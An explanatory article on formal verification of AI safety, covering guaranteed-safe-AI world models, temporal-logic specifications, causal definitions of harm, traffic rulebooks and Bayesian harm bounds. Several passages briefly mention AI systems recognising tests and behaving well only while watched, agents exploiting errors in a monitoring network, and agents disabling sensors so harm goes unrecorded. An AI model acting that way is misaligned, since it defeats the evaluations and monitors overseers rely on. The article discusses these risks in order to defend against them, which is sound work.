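# Formal specification and verification of AI safety requirements, and who decides acceptable behaviour

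## What does it mean to specify and verify that an AI system is safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, some researchers have tried to extend it to artificial intelligence, where the requirement might be that a car keeps a minimum distance from everything around it, or that a machine for making DNA to order never produces certain pathogens. This takes a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, a mathematical description of the world the system acts in, and a procedure for checking the system against both. It also takes a decision about where acceptable behaviour ends, which mathematics does not provide.

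### Testing, verification and validation

People mostly come to trust software by trying it out. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the computer scientist Tony Hoare described how a programmer runs a program on particular cases, changes it when the results are unsatisfactory, and after enough successes believes that it will always work. Those successes don't justify the belief. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover all of them at once by reasoning about the text of the program.

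This gap is a bigger problem for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour before attackers do, find real faults, but finding none does little to prove that a system is safe. Testing also assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles on similar roads, among drivers who behave as they did during the test. But people may well drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A system could also recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, as some frontier models had begun to do by 2026.

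Instead of testing a system on a sample of cases, a person verifying it builds a mathematical model of every case the system could encounter, then proves that the requirement holds in all of them. The proof doesn't cover cases the model leaves out.

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. Forty years after his first paper on the subject, Hoare (2009) wrote in *Retrospective* that "verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". For example, a warehouse robot may be proven never to exceed walking pace and still crush someone's foot at half that speed. The proof would be correct, but the requirement would have limited the robot's speed without ensuring that it didn't injure people's feet.

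### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues call AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee "guaranteed safe AI", and define them using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description, usually probabilistic, of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It predicts what would happen after a given output from the AI. Without one, a verifier can check only inputs and outputs, so it could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain string, but not that its advice never harms anyone. Under the definition, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and modellers who are unsure should, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. Human behaviour is hard to model, and one way to handle it is nondeterminism, in which the model leaves open which of several behaviours a person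 will choose and the proof must hold for all of them.

The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. It usually differs from the reward functions developers use to train AI systems, because a system must be able, at least in principle, to satisfy it completely, after which optimising further gains nothing.

The verifier is the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Its result may be an outright proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is within reach, it may be an estimate that converges on such a bound as computers spend longer on it. A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification in the model. Ideally it also produces a certificate, such as a proof, which is hard to find but easy to check; a few hundred lines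 of code can check a proof that took enormous effort to discover. It does not matter how developers produced the AI system, or whether anyone understands its insides, so long as the check goes through. (Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a scale of levels, and count only the stronger versions as guaranteed safe.)

The definition also requires the specification to encode "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The mathematical version of the definition barely reflects this requirement. It treats a specification as a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy π (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) together with a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set", which the mathematical definition leaves open.

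Somebody has to choose the acceptability criteria, meaning the limits and rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. This choice is therefore a fourth part of the problem, and improving the other three will not settle it. Because the definition includes the word "ideally", a company that set its own limits in private could arguably still meet the definition while falling short of the ideal.

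Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal specifications make democratic oversight easier. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions from which they deduce that a system is safe enough, and regulators or the public can then challenge them. Society could also mandate a risk curve, which sets the maximum yearly frequency of accidents of each size. This is an advantage over a standard that nobody outside the company can inspect, but being able to read a limit does not give people a say in setting it.

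### A robot with three roads to cross

For example, a delivery robot has to cross three roads on each trip. It can take each crossing fast, with a collision probability of 0.002, or slowly, with a collision probability of 0.0005. The probability of a collision over the whole trip may be at most 0.003. Which plans may the robot follow?

A trip is safe only if all three crossings are, so the verifier multiplies the probabilities of crossing each road safely and subtracts the product from one to get the probability of an unsafe trip. Three fast crossings give 1 − 0.998³ = 0.00599, about twice the limit. Three slow ones give 1 − 0.9995³ = 0.00150. One fast and two slow crossings give 1 − 0.998 × 0.9995² = 0.002998, which is below the limit by about two millionths. There are eight possible plans, because each of the three roads can be crossed at either speed, but the order of the speeds doesn't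 affect the result.

| Fast crossings | Slow crossings | Number of plans | Collision probability | At most 0.003? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.00150 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.002998 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.00449 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.00599 | no |

The world model consists of the two probabilities, the number of roads, and the assumption that the risk at one crossing does not depend on what happened at the previous one. The guarantee does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as rain or a closed road that forces a fourth crossing. The specification is an inequality stating that the probability of a collision on a trip is at most 0.003. The verifier is a multiplication that anyone can repeat on a calculator. Verification is much harder for a system that contains a neural network and operates in a city.

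If the makers instead tested the riskiest plan, three fast crossings, on 100 trips, the chance of seeing no collisions would be 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 55%, even though that plan carries twice the permitted risk. To be 95% confident that a plan meets the limit, they would need about 1,000 trips without a collision, and they would have to start again for the next plan. The proof covers all eight plans, including those that nobody has tried, but it still depends on observation. It is only as good as the figure of 0.002, which most likely comes from watching robots cross roads.

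The model does not determine the 0.003 limit. If the limit were 0.005, the plans with two fast crossings would pass as well. If it were 0.001, no plan would pass and the robot would stay in the depot. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day just inside the 0.003 limit will have about three collisions a day, which may sound different from "0.3%" to pedestrians on those roads. A shop that wants fast deliveries and a pedestrian who gains nothing from them have reason to prefer different limits. Whoever wrote the rule also decided to count risk per trip rather than per year, and to count a bumped ankle and a death as the same event. All of these choices came before the proof, and the verifier would have worked equally well with others.

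### From program proofs to AI

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces proofs about programs to a talk that Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in June 1949. Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition, which is much easier if the total of each column has been written down, because each column can then be checked separately. He proposed that programmers likewise write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points. His example was a routine that computes factorials using only addition. To prove that the routine stops, the programmer names a quantity that shrinks at every step and reaches zero when the machine stops.

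Robert Floyd reworked the idea for flowcharts in 1967, and two years later Hoare gave it the form that students still learn. The notation P {Q} R means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and a twelve-line proof shows that the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y. Hoare points out that the proof guarantees this result only if the program finishes. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever and never gives the user an answer, but the theorem is still true. Even for a one-line program, a correct proof can leave out something the user plainly wanted.

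Hoare also said that the compiler and the hardware need proofs of their own, and that even then confidence is limited by the reliability of the electronics. Everything that must be right for a proof to establish its stated conclusion is usually called the trusted base. This includes the specification, the model, the assumptions and the program that checks the proof.

In 1979, despite the early enthusiasm for proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs would never play the part in software engineering that they play in mathematics, because real programs keep changing and their specifications are too complex. Both objections are stronger for AI systems, because developers retrain them often and nobody has fully described the jobs they do. Hoare later conceded that it was a basic mistake to set proof against testing, since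 engineers need both. But he also observed that industry had finally accepted analysis of program text because it can find flaws that hackers exploit and that no reasonable test strategy would reach. Anyone who expects AI systems to face determined attackers, or to become attackers, has the same reason to want proofs.

Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the classic verification task as M ⊨ P, read "the model M satisfies the property P". Programs that run in a changing environment also need a description of that environment, E, which people verifying a program often write down to make their assumptions explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) applies this scheme to systems that contain machine learning. A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a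 counterexample if the answer is no. For a car in rush-hour traffic, each input is hard to provide. It may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter, and if the modellers allow for every conceivable behaviour, the tool reports too many spurious faults to be useful. It is also hard to write a specification for "recognises a pedestrian". The paper suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole car rather than the recognition component, since "keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving" is easy enough to write down.

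Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems*, where they call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area. However clever an AI system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation, so people can let a system they do not trust write both the code and the proof that the code is safe. Hardware would then run only code that comes with such a proof, which would make enforcement automatic. A valid proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong, so Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. The safety standards would be "agreed upon by society", much as drug makers must satisfy a public regulator before they sell a drug.

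### Standing among research priorities

Formal guarantees are a recognised research goal but are still some way from current practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from an international meeting of scientists, states that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but also that present methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. More than a hundred participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to update the priorities. They kept quantitative verification as one of three approaches to checking a system, alongside red-teaming and research into models' behaviour and internal workings. They no longer mentioned a 100% guarantee, and they judged the current methods neither common nor practical for frontier systems. The candidates for proof that both meetings named are outside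 the models themselves: the code that AI systems write, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the barriers meant to contain it.

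## How is acceptable behaviour written in a formal language?

Hoare's notation describes the state of a machine before a program starts and after it finishes. That suits a division routine, but a delivery robot may run for years, and people care about what it does while it runs. For such systems, engineers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli brought it into the study of programs in 1977.

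### Always, eventually, until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about a single run of a system. A run is an endless sequence of moments, and at each moment some basic facts, such as "the robot is on a road", are either true or false. A formula combines these facts using "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (⇒), along with four temporal operators:

- X a (next): a is true at the next moment.
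- F a (eventually): a is true now or at some later moment.
- G a (always): a is true now and at every later moment.
- a U b (until): b becomes true now or later, and a is true at every moment before that.

G ¬collision means that the robot never collides, and G (order ⇒ F delivery) means that every order eventually leads to a delivery. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a delivery after ten years would satisfy the second formula. Engineers therefore often add a time limit. For example, F≤10 delivery means that the delivery happens within ten steps.

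An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, which is too strict for a robot that has a small chance of a collision on every trip. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds an operator P for probabilities. P≥0.99 [ F delivery ] is true in a state if a run starting there has at least a 99% chance of containing a delivery. In PCTL each temporal operator must appear directly inside a P, while the larger language PCTL* allows a whole LTL formula there.

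Counting each crossing as one step, the delivery robot's requirement is:

P≤0.003 [ F≤3 collision ]

Read aloud, this is "the probability that a collision happens within the next three crossings is at most 0.003". A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it. The "until" operator closes that loophole:

P≥0.997 [ ¬collision U delivered ]

In words, the requirement is that "with probability at least 0.997, the robot delivers the parcel and has no collision before it does". If the robot delivers whenever it gets across all three roads, the plan with one fast crossing still passes, with a probability of 0.997002. Staying in the depot now fails, because the probability of delivery is zero.

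A P can also stand inside another P:

P≥1 [ G (at_kerb ⇒ P≤0.001 [ X collision ]) ]

This means that, with probability 1, whenever the robot is at a kerb, its chance of a collision on the next crossing is at most 0.001. The plan that passed the previous check fails this one because its fast crossing has a 0.002 risk of collision. A limit per crossing and a limit per trip are different rules, even though both might start as "the robot must cross roads safely".

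### Formulas from structured English

Few engineers can write such formulas reliably. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended a NASA tool called FRET, which accepts requirements in a restricted form of English and translates them into PCTL*. The engineer fills in fixed slots, such as the condition, the component, the probability and the timing. One requirement, for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself, concerns runway incursions, where something is on the runway that should not be there. Whenever this happens, the detector must with probability above 0.9999 notice it within ten time steps. FRET produces:

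P≥1 [ G (incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ]) ]

The team considered carefully where to put the probability. If it applied to the whole sentence instead, as in P>0.9999 [ G (incursion ⇒ F≤10 detected) ], a detector that never worked could pass. This would happen if incursions occurred on fewer than one flight in 10,000, because nearly every flight would then have nothing to detect.

FRET could express 334 (about 85%) of the 391 probabilistic requirements that the team collected from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation company. This figure measures how much the restricted English covers, not how often the formulas match what engineers meant. FRET could express all 21 aviation requirements, but confirming that the formulas had the intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion with the company. The team also checked the tool's formulas against separately computed answers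 on more than 7,000 small random models, and found errors they could easily have missed by eye. Even so, one requirement in the published table asks in English for a probability "greater than 0.99%", while its formula requires more than 0.9999.

Language models can translate freer English into linear temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested several models on requirements without probabilities and found their accuracy good enough to be useful in practice. The models did best where a clear condition led to a clear response, and worse on permissions and exclusions. On one requirement, they often swapped the "if" and the "then".

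### What a reward function leaves out

Developers commonly train AI agents to maximise a reward function, which scores their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that specifications can express properties that reward functions typically cannot. The simplest example is a hard limit on probability.

Suppose each fast crossing saves the delivery robot a minute. Its makers give it one point per minute saved and deduct a fixed penalty for any trip with a collision. Three fast crossings give the best average score if the penalty is below about 668 points, and three slow ones do if it is higher. No penalty makes one fast crossing the best plan, although it is the quickest plan that the 0.003 limit allows. The makers could write a reward that gives points for exactly one fast crossing, but they would first need to work out that this is the quickest plan within the limit.

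Other requirements compare several runs. For example, the robot should drive the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. No single run can violate this rule, because a slow crossing in front of an inspector is fine and so is a fast one with nobody there. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs whose conditions differ only in whether the inspector is present. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Neither a reward that scores one run at a time nor ordinary LTL can capture it, so logicians have built extensions of LTL in which one formula can refer to two or more runs.

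Some requirements also concern what would have happened otherwise. These matter most when specifying that a system must not do harm.

### Harm compared with what?

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government-funded research programme, gives an example of a specification that combines probability with a counterfactual. The specification caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

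A medical example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why this is useful. Half of all patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. A reward that counts survivors would be the same for both treatments, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody.

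A specification might require a probability of at most 0.05 that a patient dies but would have lived without treatment. To check this, the verifier needs a causal model of the patients. Richens and colleagues assume that 50% would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and these traits are independent. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients, and the probability that a patient is allergic but would have recovered untreated is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so treatment 2 fails the requirement. Treatment 1 passes because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

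"Without treatment" is only one possible baseline. The table uses the same model to give the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the baseline.

| What the doctor does | Baseline: no treatment | Baseline: treatment 1 | Baseline: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.05, treatment 1 passes if the baseline is no treatment but fails if it is treatment 2. The baseline action itself always passes, since no action is harmful compared with itself. If the baseline is doing nothing, a medical AI that never treats anyone passes, even though half its patients die. A usable specification would need a separate requirement about benefit.

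Richens and colleagues think the right baseline depends on the question. If a doctor withholds a standard treatment, the natural baseline is giving that treatment, but for a passer-by with no duty to help, it is doing nothing. They offer no general method for choosing a baseline.

The figure of 0.1 also depends on an assumption that a clinical trial could not test. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, treatment 2 would do no harm in this sense. If all of them were robust, the figure would be 0.2. The trial would show the same survival rates in either case, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

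### A causal definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing in place of a default action. Each outcome has a utility for the person, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the utility of the outcome is below the default.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

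The harm is "strict" if the action also meets condition H3, that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

The definition depends mostly on what "caused" means. Under the obvious test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test, which lets the modeller keep some other facts fixed at their actual values while changing the action.

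The causal definition of harm has been applied to a puzzle from the philosophical literature. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body, which would have killed him anyway. If an event harms someone only when they would have been better off without it, the heart attack did Batman no harm, which seems wrong. But the cannonball did not kill him. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and harmed him if the default is being alive. The same reasoning applies to a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

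The definition gives a less settled answer about a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The crash is eight seconds away, and Bob, at the wheel, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the crash would have. Let being unhurt have utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the crash 0, with a default of 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is below the default. H2 also holds, because if the modeller holds fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve. The car therefore harmed him. But if its only alternative was to do nothing, he would have been hurt more, so H3 fails and the maker can argue that the harm was justified.

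Bob disagrees because he believes he could have steered round the obstacle and back into his lane if the car had alerted him. With "alert Bob" as a third option in the model, H3 holds and the harm is strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this dispute. Their definition shows where the two sides differ, which is useful in a courtroom, but a verifier cannot give an answer until someone specifies which options to include.

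Richens and colleagues object that the permissive test finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to help, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so he dies either way. But if the modeller holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so under the definition the officer harmed him by staying on the bank.

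Beckers and colleagues raise their own objection to default actions. If a doctor gives the standard medicine and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, the doctor has plainly harmed the patient. Yet if the standard medicine is also the default action, the harm comes out as zero. Richens and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose that default, and that "no treatment" gives the right answer here. That is fair, but someone then has to know the right answer to pick the default. The alternative definition from Beckers and colleagues has the same weakness. Under it, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country where they can't.

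Checking the definition also quickly becomes infeasible as models grow, because it means going through the possible alternatives and the sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect the models that matter to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their own simple drug model has a continuous range of doses.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Traffic law is a more promising source of specifications, because much of it is already written as rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to translate it into temporal logic, including German rules on overtaking and following distance. But a driver cannot always obey every rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people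 drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident. If a single formula joins all the rules with "and", every option violates it, so it cannot help in choosing between them.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how they specified behaviour for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule assigns a number to every possible course of events, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For collisions with people, the number could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking reduces the violation even when a collision is unavoidable. A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates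 less. Swerving across a double white line is better than hitting an obstacle because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line.

The ranking need not be complete. Wongpiromsarn suggests that the safety of property and the safety of animals may not be comparable. If one option is better for property and the other for animals, the rulebook leaves the choice open, and developers can add a priority later.

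Priorities can have uncomfortable results. Censi and colleagues gave their planning software a scenario in which a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car's braking is limited, so it cannot avoid a collision. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way there, so the crash was harder but was not the car's fault.

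The company's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They considered every priority open to discussion except putting human safety first, and they wanted regulation, rather than engineers, to set the important ones. One ranking may not suit every vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may outrank staying on the correct side of the road.

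A strict ranking has another problem when the future is uncertain. If avoiding collisions comes first, any reduction in collision risk, however tiny, outweighs everything below it, and the delivery robot must always make three slow crossings. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk threshold and counts only the excess as a violation, max(risk − threshold, 0). With a threshold of 0.003 for collisions, the plan with one fast crossing and the plan with none both score zero, so the robot can use a lower-priority rule about speed to choose the faster plan, a result that no fine could produce.

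### When a network decides what counts as a pedestrian

The formulas so far assume that facts such as "pedestrian ahead" are simply true or false. On a real street, the car's software has to determine this from camera images. One way is to keep the requirement in logic and use a trained neural network to detect pedestrians. A requirement could then be that whenever the network detects a pedestrian ahead, the car stops in time with probability at least 0.9999.

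A proof of this covers only what the network labels as a pedestrian. If the network misses 1 in 100 real pedestrians, and the car has no other reason to stop for them, the car fails to stop for about 1 pedestrian in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, even though the proof is correct. The average may also hide who bears the risk. If most of the people the network misses are wheelchair users, the guarantee could protect them very little.

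Optimisation can make this worse. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for a concept may track it well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for the proxy, an instance of Goodhart's law. A planner that searches for the fastest route satisfying the formula would tend to favour approaches from which the network fails to detect people, because the car never has to stop on those routes.

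Where possible, it seems better to put the network in the system under test than in the specification. Some of the aviation requirements that Mavridou and colleagues formalised do this. These requirements compare the estimate from the aircraft's sensors, some of which use neural networks, with the true value in the model, so a recognition error counts as a violation. This moves the difficulty into the world model, which must describe how often and in what conditions the network errs.

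### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort ways of specifying safety into levels 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The delivery robot can illustrate most of these levels.

| Level | What the specification consists of | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The makers set no safety requirement |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | A panel watches trips and rates them |
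| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | A language model applies the rule "don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | P≤0.003 [ F≤3 collision ] |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks for some human concepts | The robot must stop when a network detects a pedestrian |
| 5 | Many parts that AI systems write and people audit | AI drafts hundreds of traffic rules and people check each one |
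| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | The robot harms nobody, under a full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | The robot does right by everyone, everywhere |

The levels are ordered more by ambition than by reliability. A Level 3 rule against collisions covers little, but people can read it and agree on what it means. A Level 4 rule covers more, but it can fail whenever the network it relies on fails. A Level 6 specification that uses "harm" has to include a baseline or default, and reasonable people disagree about what that should be. Level 7 would require settling every dispute like the one between Bob and the car maker before it arose, which looks unachievable as long as the people involved want different things.

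## Where does the world model come from, and does it match the world?

Without a world model, a verifier can check rules about a system's outputs but not about what those outputs cause. For example, it can check that a machine that makes DNA to order never prints certain banned sequences. To check that nothing the machine prints ever makes anyone ill, the verifier needs a world model that describes the biology, what the customer does with the DNA and who comes near it.

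The model has to be detailed enough for the rule to be stated in it. "The robot keeps a metre away from people" can't be stated in a traffic model that records only how many vehicles pass each hour. Dalrymple and colleagues note, though, that a coarser model may be easier to prove things about, but its predictions may be less accurate.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in the same way as specifications, this time from Level 0 to Level 5.

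| Level | What the world model consists of | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the code | The makers train the robot on recorded trips and write down nothing about traffic |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network predicts the next few seconds of the robot's camera footage |
| 2 | An AI system that generates cause-and-effect models with probabilities, which people test against models they already trust | Engineers check that the system gives enough weight to published models of how pedestrians cross roads |
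| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have audited completely | Traffic engineers go through every variable and every probability |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A braking model comes with a proof that it never underestimates the stopping distance |
| 5 | Nothing; the requirement must hold in every possible world | The speed controller rejects any command above 6 km/h, whatever the sensors report |

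Levels 0 and 5 do not use a world model. At Level 0, the makers rely on assumptions they never wrote down. At Level 5, the proof assumes nothing about the surroundings, so it can mostly cover only rules about the system's outputs, such as a limit on speed commands. One system can mix levels, using strict models of its own machinery and weaker models of the people around it.

### Models that experts write or audit

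Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. The people who write a model know best what its assumptions are and where it stops applying. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at Level 4 or 5, though Level 3 seems closer, because nobody derives an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics. They also concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of an economy, an ecosystem or the users of an AI system.

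A language model could write most of the world model instead, as a probabilistic program. This is ordinary code that includes random draws. Each run gives one possible course of events, and many runs show how likely each outcome is.

For example, suppose the collision figures for the delivery robot came from dry days. A language model writes a program that picks the weather at random, with a 10% chance of rain, and triples the risk at every crossing if it rains. The plan with one fast crossing has a collision probability of about 0.0030 on a dry trip and 0.0090 on a wet one. The average is 0.9 × 0.0030 + 0.1 × 0.0090 = 0.0036, so the plan, which passed under the old world model, now exceeds the limit of 0.003.

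A traffic engineer who audits this program can find the line about rain and ask where the 10% came from. Noticing that the program has no line about ice is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with this method. An audit alone won't establish that accuracy, because a program can be easy to read and still make wrong predictions.

### Many theories at once

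The third method avoids choosing a single model. A system that learns from data may find several theories that fit what it has seen but disagree about what happens next, and many machine-learning methods confidently pick one anyway. Bayesian inference keeps them all and gives each a probability. If D is the data so far and τ is a theory, then

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ).

The prior, P(τ), is the theory's probability before any data, and P(D | τ) is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The result, P(τ | D), is the posterior, the theory's probability given that data.

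The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has built a research programme called "Scientist AI" on this idea. The system uses a posterior over theories as its world model, and answers questions about what an action would lead to without acting itself. Under the prior described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), if two theories fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter description is exponentially more likely. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all interesting theories, so the plan is to train neural networks to propose theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

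In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how such a system could block dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The member with the correct theory may lose a vote, but if the committee always uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it never underestimates the true probability. Some members hold absurd theories that predict harm from every action, so the committee should consider only theories that are still plausible.

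To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them from the highest posterior to the lowest. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Let τ\* be the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the makers will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every action,

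P(harm | action, τ\*) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, τ) among the theories τ that the system has kept.

The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, even if unlucky data lower it for a while. That bound is more than α, and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always stays in the plausible set. Its harm probability therefore can't be higher than the highest in that set.

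Suppose the delivery robot is considering a new route and has four theories about it:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the combined posterior | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic is as usual | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Traffic is a little heavier | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| One crossing has poor visibility | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Lorries come out of a building site | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

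If the robot averages over the theories, the collision probability is 0.0024 and the route passes the 0.003 limit. With α = 0.1, the robot keeps the first two theories, and the route also passes, with a bound of 0.002. With α = 0.05, it keeps the third as well, and the route fails, with a bound of 0.004. With α = 0.01, it also counts the lorries, and the bound is 0.05.

The required confidence limits how large α can be. If all four theories started with a prior of 0.25, a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the robot has to allow for the lorries and stay off the route until more data rules them out. With α = 0.1, the guarantee holds with a probability of less than 60%. If the robot had started with a million equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.00000005, and the robot would have to keep almost any theory that the data had not made extremely unlikely.

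### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, which is a demanding assumption when the theories describe a city. Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong, but they leave this as an open problem. The bound also assumes exact posteriors, whereas a real system would use a neural network's estimates. If the network screens an AI agent's actions, the agent might learn to find the cases where those estimates are wrong.

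Somebody also has to supply information about harm. The data may not distinguish "harm occurred" from "the sensors recorded harm", because the two theories make the same predictions while the sensors work. An agent that disabled the sensors would be harmful under the first theory and safe under the second. The cautious rule helps because, with a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the sensors first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system can then block the first attempt to tamper.

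Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten levers whose average payouts depend on ten hidden binary digits, so it has 1,024 candidate theories. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so profit conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games, a small α led to few explosions but low rewards, because the system blocked nearly every action. When α was near 1, the system allowed nearly every action and explosions were frequent. For intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is weak support for using the rule in practice, even though the true theory was guaranteed to be among the candidates.

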